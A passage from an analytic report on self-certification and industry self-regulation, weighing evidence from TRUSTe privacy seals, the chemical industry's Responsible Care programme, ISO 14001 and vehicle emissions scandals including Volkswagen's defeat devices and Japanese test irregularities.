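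It is hard to know which sites deserve trust, so Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites. The software typed a different email address into every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on the company's advisory board. He matched the ratings for about half a million popular websites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, a business association that also handles complaints.

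| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal (about 3.8 in every 1,000, compared with 1.7). Nearly 19 in 20 TRUSTe members were still trustworthy, so the seal was hardly a warning sign, but visitors would have done slightly better to ignore it than to trust a site because of it.

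Popular or commercial sites might be both riskier and more likely to buy seals, which would produce the same pattern without any fault in the scheme. Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org, and seals were still associated with lower trustworthiness. Elaborate sites might also have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simple ones. When he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was about half as strong but still statistically significant.

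BBBOnLine had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Its members look more trustworthy than other sites, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected among 287 sites picked at random. The stricter seal also attracted few customers. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

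Edelman suggests that websites might keep paying for a seal that carries no information because some users are slow to learn and others are naïve. A certifier that starts with reputable members earns a good name, and less reputable firms can then profit from it until users catch on. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Between 2000 and 2006, the number of untrustworthy members doubled from about 26 to 53, although total membership barely grew.

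However, Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he applied recent ratings to all the old lists. This treats a site that turned bad after getting its seal as untrustworthy from the start, and a site that closed before SiteAdvisor began rating would probably have no rating. Similarly, the main comparison shows that the seal was a poor guide in 2006, but not whether careless sites sought the seal or sites became careless after getting it. Edelman calls the result adverse selection, which is the likelier reading when a certifier checks so little, but to establish this he would need ratings from before the sites applied.

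### TRUSTe's reply and the regulator's case

Edelman circulated a draft in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion. The company wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. This objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about its use of personal information, and a site could bombard people with email without breaking the rules. Maxmoolah.com, a member on Edelman's list of bad examples, sent a test address 485 messages a week or passed the address to others who did, and its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. A member could therefore meet TRUSTe's standard and still do things that most visitors would have expected the seal to rule out.

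TRUSTe also disputed individual cases. It said that, of four sites Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme and one, Funwebproducts.com, had never had a seal and was on the public list because of a database error. Edelman took his data from that list, so such errors could affect his result, but more than half of the 50 untrustworthy members would have to be mistakes before TRUSTe's rate fell to that of other sites.

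The dispute about enforcement is harder to resolve from outside. According to Edelman, users had sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to require a change from a member. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and named Gratis Internet, which it had publicly expelled before the New York attorney general sued Gratis. Edelman says that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and that the lawsuit then revealed that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details.

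The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed both seal programmes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In November 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, alleging that the company had promised to recertify its members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let members go on calling it a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews were under 10% of the total and that most of the clients concerned were reviewed every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014).

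The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, included a payment of $200,000. That is less than $200 for each review that TRUSTe allegedly skipped, while a member might pay thousands of dollars a year. The missed reviews can't explain Edelman's figures, because his membership data end in January 2006 and the reviews were missed from 2006 onwards. But they do suggest that a certifier paid by its members risked little by checking them less often than it had promised.

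### Who joined Responsible Care

Responsible Care covered a much more dangerous business. The chemical industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council) created it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones.

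The programme required over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each firm chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. In terms of the small economic model, the safety cost of complying nominally was close to zero. The chance of a penalty was also close to zero, because the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

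To find out what kind of firm belonged, King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because the inventory includes both war gases and food colouring, they weighted each of 246 chemicals in inverse proportion to the quantity that a plant may spill before it has to alert the authorities. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

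Big plants also release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, for each year and each narrow branch of the industry. A plant's relative emissions are the standardised difference between its actual releases and this prediction, so a plant with a positive score is dirtier than its size and products would suggest. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

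In 1990, the 130 member firms had higher relative emissions than non-members and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. They were also larger, more specialised in chemicals, and better known. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students in New York which company names and brands they recognised. Membership was clearly but weakly correlated with relative emissions (0.08, compared with 0.30 for firm size).

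The timing makes it doubtful that most members joined to hide behind cleaner firms, although this result is often taken as proof that dirty firms did so. Responsible Care came with membership of the trade association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, using a similar sample, count 126 member firms in 1988, the year before the programme began. Most members in 1990 had therefore joined a lobbying organisation and acquired a code of conduct afterwards. The 1990 comparison shows mainly that large, dirty chemical companies were more likely to belong to the association.

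The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, although the estimated link was only about half as strong as in 1990. The firms that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations. In an appendix to their study of accidents from 1996 to 2010, Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found that firms with higher toxic releases in one year were more likely to be members in the next.

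Members might also look dirtier than they are because, as King and Lenox mention, they may report their releases more carefully than other firms. They may also need fewer workers for the same output, in which case a formula based on the number of employees would predict too little pollution for them. Neither explanation has been ruled out, so Responsible Care probably selects for careless firms, but only modestly.

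### What members did after joining

King and Lenox then found that from 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than similar non-members. The difference was about a twentieth of the typical spread between firms each year. When they compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, firms still appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the difference could have been due to chance. Few firms changed status in those years, so this stricter comparison relied on little data.

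King and Lenox also compared the years before and after Responsible Care started. Members and non-members had been cutting their toxic releases at about the same pace up to 1989. After that, non-members increased their annual rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. Total releases from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards firms that had not joined, which would have shielded its members from scrutiny.

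As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn, these results may partly reflect which firms chose to join. They also doubt the figures that King and Lenox used to track changes in plant size. Plants had to report each year's output as a ratio to the previous year's, and many did so incorrectly. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 8 or 80 instead of 0.8.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using instruments, which are facts that affect whether a firm joins but have no other connection with the pollution of the plant under study. For firms with several plants, as in the Dow example, these were facts about the other plants: how much of their pollution already fell under strict federal air rules, how dirty their branches of the industry were, and what sort of neighbourhoods surrounded them. For the whole sample, which includes firms with only one plant, the instruments were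 whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and what share of other plants in the same branch took part. This second set is easier to question, because a firm that had chosen to join a lobbying group by 1988 could differ from other firms in lasting ways that affect how it treats pollution. Statistical tests gave no sign of this, but passing such tests doesn't prove that the instruments are good.

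In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of that decline. This is the best evidence that a self-certified scheme made firms less careful. The method is designed to remove the effect of which firms chose to join, so the result points to moral hazard.

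But the size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, estimated that members' air pollution per employee was between 2% lower and 12% higher than it would have been without the programme, so the average effect could have been zero. In the same draft, a simple comparison without instruments put members' pollution per employee about 20% above that of non-members. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of firm that belonged, and a smaller part, if any, from membership itself.

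The draft also suggests that previously cleaner plants were more likely to increase their pollution under the programme, while some of the dirtiest improved a little, perhaps because other members pressured them or showed them cheap ways to cut waste. Only about 1% of participating plants made reductions that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could confidently credit to the programme.

### A record of expelling members

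Trade associations have few ways to punish a member that ignores the code. American antitrust law generally prevents them from fining firms or organising boycotts, and a firm that dislikes its treatment can resign. Expulsion is the main penalty left, and it deprives the association of the member's fees.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, which covered more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while the cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

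This fits Spence's condition for a useful signal. If members know that the association expels violators, a dirty firm that joins must either pay to clean up or face public expulsion, so membership is a greater burden for it than for a clean firm. But four programmes in different industries are a very small sample. The associations that expelled members may also have started with more reputable members, who were willing to vote for expulsions. Lenox himself calls the explanation speculation.

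He also discusses careful firms that stay out, which he calls loners. A clean firm with its own environmental programme may find the trade association's version a distraction or not want to share a certificate with heavy polluters. A lax scheme would not hurt such firms as long as customers and regulators judged them separately, but they would lose a good deal if a buyer or a government began to require the certificate.

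### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced that every member would have to pass an audit by an accredited outside firm, as critics of Responsible Care had asked. The audits began in 2005, members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round, and each certificate lasted three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his study with Lenox had a direct role in this change.

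The change was almost an experiment, because third-party certification replaced self-certification while the programme, the association and many of the members stayed the same. If members had slacked because checking was weak, their plants should have improved after 2005 compared with plants outside the programme.

A preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, seemed to show this. Emissions from members' plants fell relative to others once the audits began, although the pace of decline did not change. However, the published version (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which used 821 plants observed between 1996 and 2010 and instruments for the decision to join, found no discernible effect of the audits on emissions across a variety of statistical models. The draft is still in circulation,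 so anyone who cites it for the benefits of auditing is citing a finding that the researchers later dropped from their conclusions.

One reason for the disappointing result may be what the auditors examined. They certified that a company had a management system for setting goals and checking its progress, but not that it met any level of emissions, so a plant could be certified without polluting less. If members also chose and paid their auditors, as firms usually do, the audits may have been lenient. A randomised study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement distorts what auditors report.

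The comparison group had also changed. By 2002, government rules covered about 75% of the activities in the original Responsible Care codes, compared with 13% in 1988, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite in their draft. The law therefore required firms outside the programme to do much of what members had promised, so the audits checked members' compliance with promises that added little to the law.

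### Accidents and pollution may respond differently

Accidents are probably a closer parallel for frontier AI than emissions are, and the evidence on Responsible Care is more favourable for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, when members still certified themselves. To account for self-selection, they used pollution rules that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect accidents at its plants. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%.

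This is a large effect, and it comes from two of the same people who found that the programme raised pollution. It is also fragile. When they matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as much. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of the Responsible Care codes, the main method gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants. That is larger than its reduction for all accidents, which is hard to explain unless accidents were counted differently in the two estimates. Still, all three estimates point towards fewer accidents, and the smallest implies savings of about $180 million a year.

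A scheme can reduce accidents and still raise pollution, because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the damage from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) puts the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Other members' advice about preventing explosions is therefore worth having even if nobody checks whether a firm follows it. Advice about reducing emissions often costs money to follow and brings the firm little in return. In the terms of the small model, the net safety cost S was low or negative for accidents and positive for pollution, so honest compliance paid only for accidents.

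Accidents at one firm also hurt its rivals. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover between chemical companies grew after the industry's big crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. Members, including careless ones, therefore gained from the programme whether or not they became safer.

The later switch to outside audits seems to have made no difference to accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change elsewhere. It finds no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected in a sample of that size. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran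 estimated the effect of belonging to the programme, while Li and colleagues estimated the effect of adding outside audits for firms that already belonged. Both could be right if members learned from each other in the 1990s and the auditors had little to add.

### A standard with outside audits from the start

The strongest evidence in favour of certification concerns ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Like the reformed Responsible Care, it requires a management system and an outside audit but sets no limit on pollution. Unlike Responsible Care, it is not a condition of trade association membership, so firms adopt it because they want the certificate.

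*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American plants that count as major sources of air pollution and found that plants with the certificate reduced their emissions more than plants without it. In a separate study of nearly 3,700 plants, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified plants complied better with the Clean Air Act than they would have without the certificate, after accounting for each plant's earlier compliance and the possibility that better-run plants were the ones that signed up. Toffel (2006), using a different method of matching plants, also found that certified plants cut pollution more.

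Other researchers have found smaller benefits. King and two colleagues reported in 2005 that certification showed outsiders that a plant had a system for improvement, but was not associated with lower emissions. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that the standard might reduce on-site pollution at large firms. They found no reduction in the waste that plants sent elsewhere, and no benefit at small firms. In an earlier draft, Nemati and colleagues found an on-site effect only among the 10% of plants with the largest releases.

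Outside audits may not explain why ISO 14001 had better results than the early Responsible Care, which lacked them. The chemical association modelled its 2005 audits on those of ISO 14001, and they produced no visible change. Perhaps the difference lies in who joins. Firms that seek a demanding certificate one plant at a time may already intend to improve, while a trade association enrols any firm that pays its dues. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for such intentions, but they could only correct for differences that were recorded. Government oversight is another possible explanation, because every plant in their sample was a major source under the Clean Air Act and could expect inspectors with legal powers.

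King and Lenox made a similar point about nuclear power. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a much better reputation than Responsible Care. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Few companies were involved and regulation had reduced competition between them, so a careful operator had less to fear from a careless one.

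### Firms that went out of business

These studies show who joins a scheme and how members behave, but not which firms survive in the market. A plant reports its toxic releases only while it is operating, so it drops out of the data when it closes. King and Lenox analysed firms that left the association, but most of those firms presumably went on making chemicals. If clean manufacturers had been closing because dirtier members with the same badge could undercut them, the comparisons of emissions would not have shown this.

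Closures could distort the results. If the dirtiest non-members shut down during the 1990s, the remaining non-members would look cleaner on average and members would look worse by comparison, even though no firm had changed its conduct. Studies that follow each plant from year to year avoid most of this problem, but Edelman's comparison of websites at a single date does not.

The closest evidence on the financial effects of certification comes from online shopping. Edelman cites work by Michael Baye and John Morgan, who found that merchants with seals on price comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. A careless merchant with a seal would presumably enjoy the same premium. Neither study has the records of prices, sales and closures needed to show whether such merchants took sales from careful ones, or whether any careful merchants closed as a result.

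King and Lenox remarked that even their own question would be almost impossible to answer in many industries, because few industries have to publish data like those in the Toxic Release Inventory.

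## Vehicle emissions: declared results against measured ones

Researchers who studied Responsible Care had to use toxic release figures that the plants reported themselves. Cars allow a better check, because an outsider can drive one on the road with an instrument fixed to its exhaust pipe and compare the measured emissions with those the manufacturer declared.

### How a car gets its certificate

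In the United States, a manufacturer tests its own cars and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which issues the certificate. The EPA then repeats the tests on a sample of models, so American cars are self-certified with spot checks. In Europe, the manufacturer pays an approved testing body, as is usual in third-party certification, and one country's approval is valid throughout the European Union.

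When the scandals of the 2010s began, both systems relied on laboratory tests. In these tests, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer (a treadmill for cars) while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also means engineers know in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

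Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A manufacturer can remove NOx from the exhaust with a trap that stores it or with a system that neutralises it by injecting urea. Both add running costs for as long as someone drives the vehicle, because the engine has to burn extra fuel from time to time to clean the trap, and drivers have to refill the urea.

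In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, looked for a team to measure diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), engineers at West Virginia University, report that they proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars with portable instruments on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for NOx and another 5 to 20 times. The second car also averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, although it met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control.

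The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, ran the official laboratory test on the same two cars, and both passed. One emitted about half the legal limit and the other a little over a third. Neither showed a fault code. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

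Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove fraud. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. Laboratory tests don't include steep hills, so an honestly designed car can emit more on the road. But Volkswagen's cars had higher road emissions in almost every kind of driving, and the company could not give regulators an innocent explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015 the company admitted the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

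According to the EPA's formal notice to the company, the software chose between the two calibrations by monitoring the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a treadmill test nobody steers, and the speed follows a published schedule. The software, a defeat device under American law, turned the emission controls fully on when the readings matched a test. In ordinary driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

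Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 model year with software that detected emissions tests, and regulators caught the company six years later. The EPA's spot checks couldn't have found the software because they repeated the test it was written to detect. Repeating a test can catch a firm that misreports its results, but not one whose product performs well only under test.

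According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. It pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. An earlier settlement cost up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back cars and compensating their owners. Together these come to as much as $32,000 for each American car. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives a reported figure of 11 million cars with the software worldwide. Authorities elsewhere were much less severe, and spread over all 11 million cars, the American total comes to about $1,700 each.

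The same agency noted that Volkswagen stood to gain better performance and fuel economy than its cars could have had with their emission controls fully working. Honest competitors had to sell against those cars. Mazda repeatedly postponed a diesel saloon planned for the American market in these years, saying it needed more time to meet the emission rules without spoiling how the car drove. Its decision to do without a urea system was partly to blame. Even so, this is about as close as the car industry comes to an example of selection by survival, and the market lost one model rather than a company.

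### Japan's certification scandals

The Volkswagen fraud may be more relevant to self-certification because the company was not the only offender. American authorities settled defeat-device cases with Fiat Chrysler in 2019 and with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, in 2020. Japan then had scandals unrelated to diesel.

Japanese manufacturers carry out many of the tests for government approval themselves. In December 2023 an outside committee reported 174 irregularities in the safety tests of Daihatsu, a maker of small cars that belongs to Toyota. They affected 64 models, including some sold under Toyota's name, and the oldest case dated from 1989. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's sensors. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. The committee blamed development schedules so tight that staff felt they could not risk failing a test.

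The transport ministry told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported improper tests on 38 current and past models. Some of the breaches do not look like attempts to make a test easier to pass. In one test for fuel leaks after a rear collision, Toyota used an 1,800 kg trolley instead of the required 1,100 kg one, and argued that this made the test harder.

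These firms made false declarations about their tests, but that does not always mean they sold unsafe cars. When the ministry retested Daihatsu's models, it found that most met the standards and let the company resume shipments, though it withdrew its approval of three small trucks. The careless firm in the small economic model saves on safety, but the Japanese firms seem to have saved much of their money on the cost of declaration, because engineers skipped or rearranged tests that their cars would probably have passed. Using false declarations to measure how careless products are will therefore overestimate the carelessness, at least in cases like these.

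The scandals do show that false declarations can last for decades at firms with good reputations. A whistleblower exposed Daihatsu's, and the others came to light because the ministry asked, so here too routine government checks didn't uncover them.

### When every manufacturer games the test

Firms can also declare results that differ from real ones without using a defeat device, and perhaps without breaking the law. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019; final version 2021) examines official fuel consumption figures in Europe. The laboratory test that produced them had existed for years, but little depended on it until 2007, when the European Union announced limits on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. No manufacturer met the limits at the time, and if they had left their cars unchanged, the fines would have averaged €1,250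 a car.

Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to find out how much fuel the cars actually consumed. Most of the cardholders drove cars provided by their employers. At each fill-up, the card recorded the amount of fuel and the driver entered the odometer reading. After unreliable entries were discarded, the dataset covered 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

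Cars launched around the turn of the century used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and cars launched in 2014 used almost 55% more. Between 2006 and 2014, official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to less than 4, while real consumption fell only from about 6.5 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65% of the apparent improvement since the rules were introduced was false.

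Company drivers may drive less economically than other people, since they don't pay for the fuel. That could explain a steady gap but not one that quadruples in a decade, unless the drivers changed too. The rise remained after controlling for model, distance driven, season and the age of the car, although its size ranged from 34 to 46 percentage points depending on the controls.

Manufacturers had many legal or nearly legal ways to produce a gap between declared and measured emissions. They could tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres before the test that measures air and rolling resistance. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. The testing bodies, which depended on manufacturers for their income, had little reason to object.

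The gap between declared and measured emissions grew at all ten of the brands with the most data, and by similar amounts across models. The whole industry changed its conduct together, much as Shleifer's argument about competition predicts, rather than careless firms displacing careful ones. A comparison of good and bad firms would have found hardly any difference.

Reynaert and Sallee then asked what would have happened to a firm that refused to game the test. They estimated how buyers trade off price, fuel costs and other features, and used these estimates to simulate a market in which firms must cut their average official fuel consumption by 5%. Honest firms comply by raising the prices of cars that use more fuel and lowering the prices of those that use less. A firm that games the test can meet the target on paper without changing its prices.

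| Firm | Change in profit without the regulation | Change in profit with the regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only one that games | +20% | +38% |
| The only one that stays honest | −10% | −16% |

Gaming the test is profitable even without regulation, because buyers who believe the official figure will pay more for the car. The regulation nearly doubles that profit. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a measure firms control, because a stricter target increases the reward for faking results as well as the benefit of complying. The figures exclude the costs of gaming, including the risk of punishment. The simulation also fixes the number of firms, so it does not show whether any would go out of business. A manufacturer that loses 16% of its profit would probably survive.

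The simulation also suggests that customers can't be relied on to punish firms that game the regulation. When the whole industry did so, buyers were €215 per household better off than under honest compliance, even if they didn't know the figures were false. They lost about €17 by choosing the wrong car and gained about €232 from lower prices. Without regulation, gaming cost them €24. The gain depends on compliance being expensive. In a version where fuel-saving technology was very cheap, buyers lost €375 when firms gamed instead of installing it. Every version had more pollution, which mostly harms people other than the buyers.

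### Inspection stations and the price of strictness

Many American states license private garages to retest cars once they are on the road. In New York the state fixes the price of an emissions test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete for customers on price, but they can by passing cars that ought to fail. The test fee is small, but a driver who comes back for repairs can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

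In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used records of 28 million tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Because newer or better-kept cars could make a station look lenient, they compared cars of the same make and model, and adjusted for model year, distance driven, year of the test and neighbourhood.

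The cars in this study had an onboard computer that records faults, and the test consists mostly of reading it. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes shortly before the test. The computer then has to rerun a series of self-checks, and any that are unfinished show up as "not ready". Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two unfinished checks, but later cars could pass with only one, so this kind of cheating was harder on them. If rivalry encouraged cheating, it should have had more effect on the older cars.

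| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

Since 93% of cars passed, an increase of 0.09 points with one more rival meant that a station passed roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They think the damage was out of proportion to that number, since the dirtiest 5% of cars cause about half of all emissions.

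They acknowledge that their results can't strictly prove that competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. But rivals had no such effect on stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and have no customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars, who are less inclined to shop around, got no extra leniency either. These findings, together with the difference between older and newer cars, make competition for customers by far the most likely explanation.

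Strict stations lost customers, as drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. Very strict stations were also less common where there was competition. The strictest tenth of stations in the state included 10.9% of those without a close rival, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one.

The typical new station was stricter than its established competitors, although Bennett and colleagues write that new stations lead the race to the bottom. New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, but those with no rival nearby were stricter by almost a full percentage point. By the paper's estimates, a new station becomes more lenient than its established competitors only when more than four of them are within two blocks, and most stations had fewer.

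The study does not establish whether strict stations went out of business, which is the most important question for selection by survival. A fifth of all stations stopped testing during the four years, and 91% of those had been testing for less than two years. Bennett and colleagues did not compare their pass rates with those of the other stations. Strict stations were scarce in crowded areas, but they may have closed there or learned to be lenient, or strict owners may have preferred quiet locations.

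New York's motor vehicle department did enforce the rules. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and visited every station at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, a total equal to about 1.5% of the stations in the study. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. If the rate was similar in these years, the chance of losing a licence over a fraudulent pass was small, and the break-even condition would favour the lenient station by a wide margin.

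Other evidence suggests that competition can discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study in which firms that had committed misconduct later did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only for firms facing competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer worker injuries.

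Both findings can be true because they concern different customers. Competition makes it easy for customers to leave a company when they learn it has injured people or broken the law. But a driver with a polluting car wants a false pass and would leave an honest garage. Competition gives customers more of what they want, so its effect on safety depends on whether they want safety and can tell when they are getting it. Misconduct also has to come to light before anyone can punish it or record it in a data set.

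### Who paid for the scandal

The Volkswagen emissions scandal hurt some of the company's competitors rather than helping them. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared other German carmakers' sales before and after September 2015 with those of non-German manufacturers, and combined this with a model of how much buyers value each car. They estimate that the scandal reduced what buyers would pay for the other German makers' vehicles by $2,057 on average and cut those firms' annual sales by 34.6%.

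The second figure is relative to the sales these firms would have made without the scandal, so it doesn't mean that their sales suddenly fell by a third. It is still a very large effect for companies that nobody had accused at the time. Buyers seem to have judged German carmakers' engineering collectively, as the public judged chemical companies after Bhopal.

This is discouraging for careful firms. A careful manufacturer in any country would have been harmed by competing with cars that looked better than they were, and a German one would also have shared the blame for them. But the other German firms were not all careful, as Daimler's settlement showed, and buyers who became suspicious of them in 2015 may have been partly right. Bachmann and colleagues measure how the scandal affected these firms, not whether they deserved it.

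### What became of Volkswagen

The year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen overtook Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker by sales, and it held that position until 2020. In both 2024 and 2025 it sold about nine million vehicles, second only to Toyota, which had by then been through the Japanese certification scandal.

The affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. In the United States, the company stopped selling diesel cars, the product that depended on the fraud. In December 2024 it agreed with its unions to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030, though mainly because of high costs, weak demand in Europe and competition from cheaper Chinese electric cars.

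The courts have been slow. In May 2025, nearly ten years after the EPA's notice, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, then the chief executive, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in September 2024, but the court halted it within weeks because of his health. Investors who say the company hid the problem from them were still pursuing a claim for billions of euros in 2025. In October 2025, a trial opened in London on whether Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the makers of Peugeot and Citroën had also used defeat devices in diesel cars, which the companies deny.

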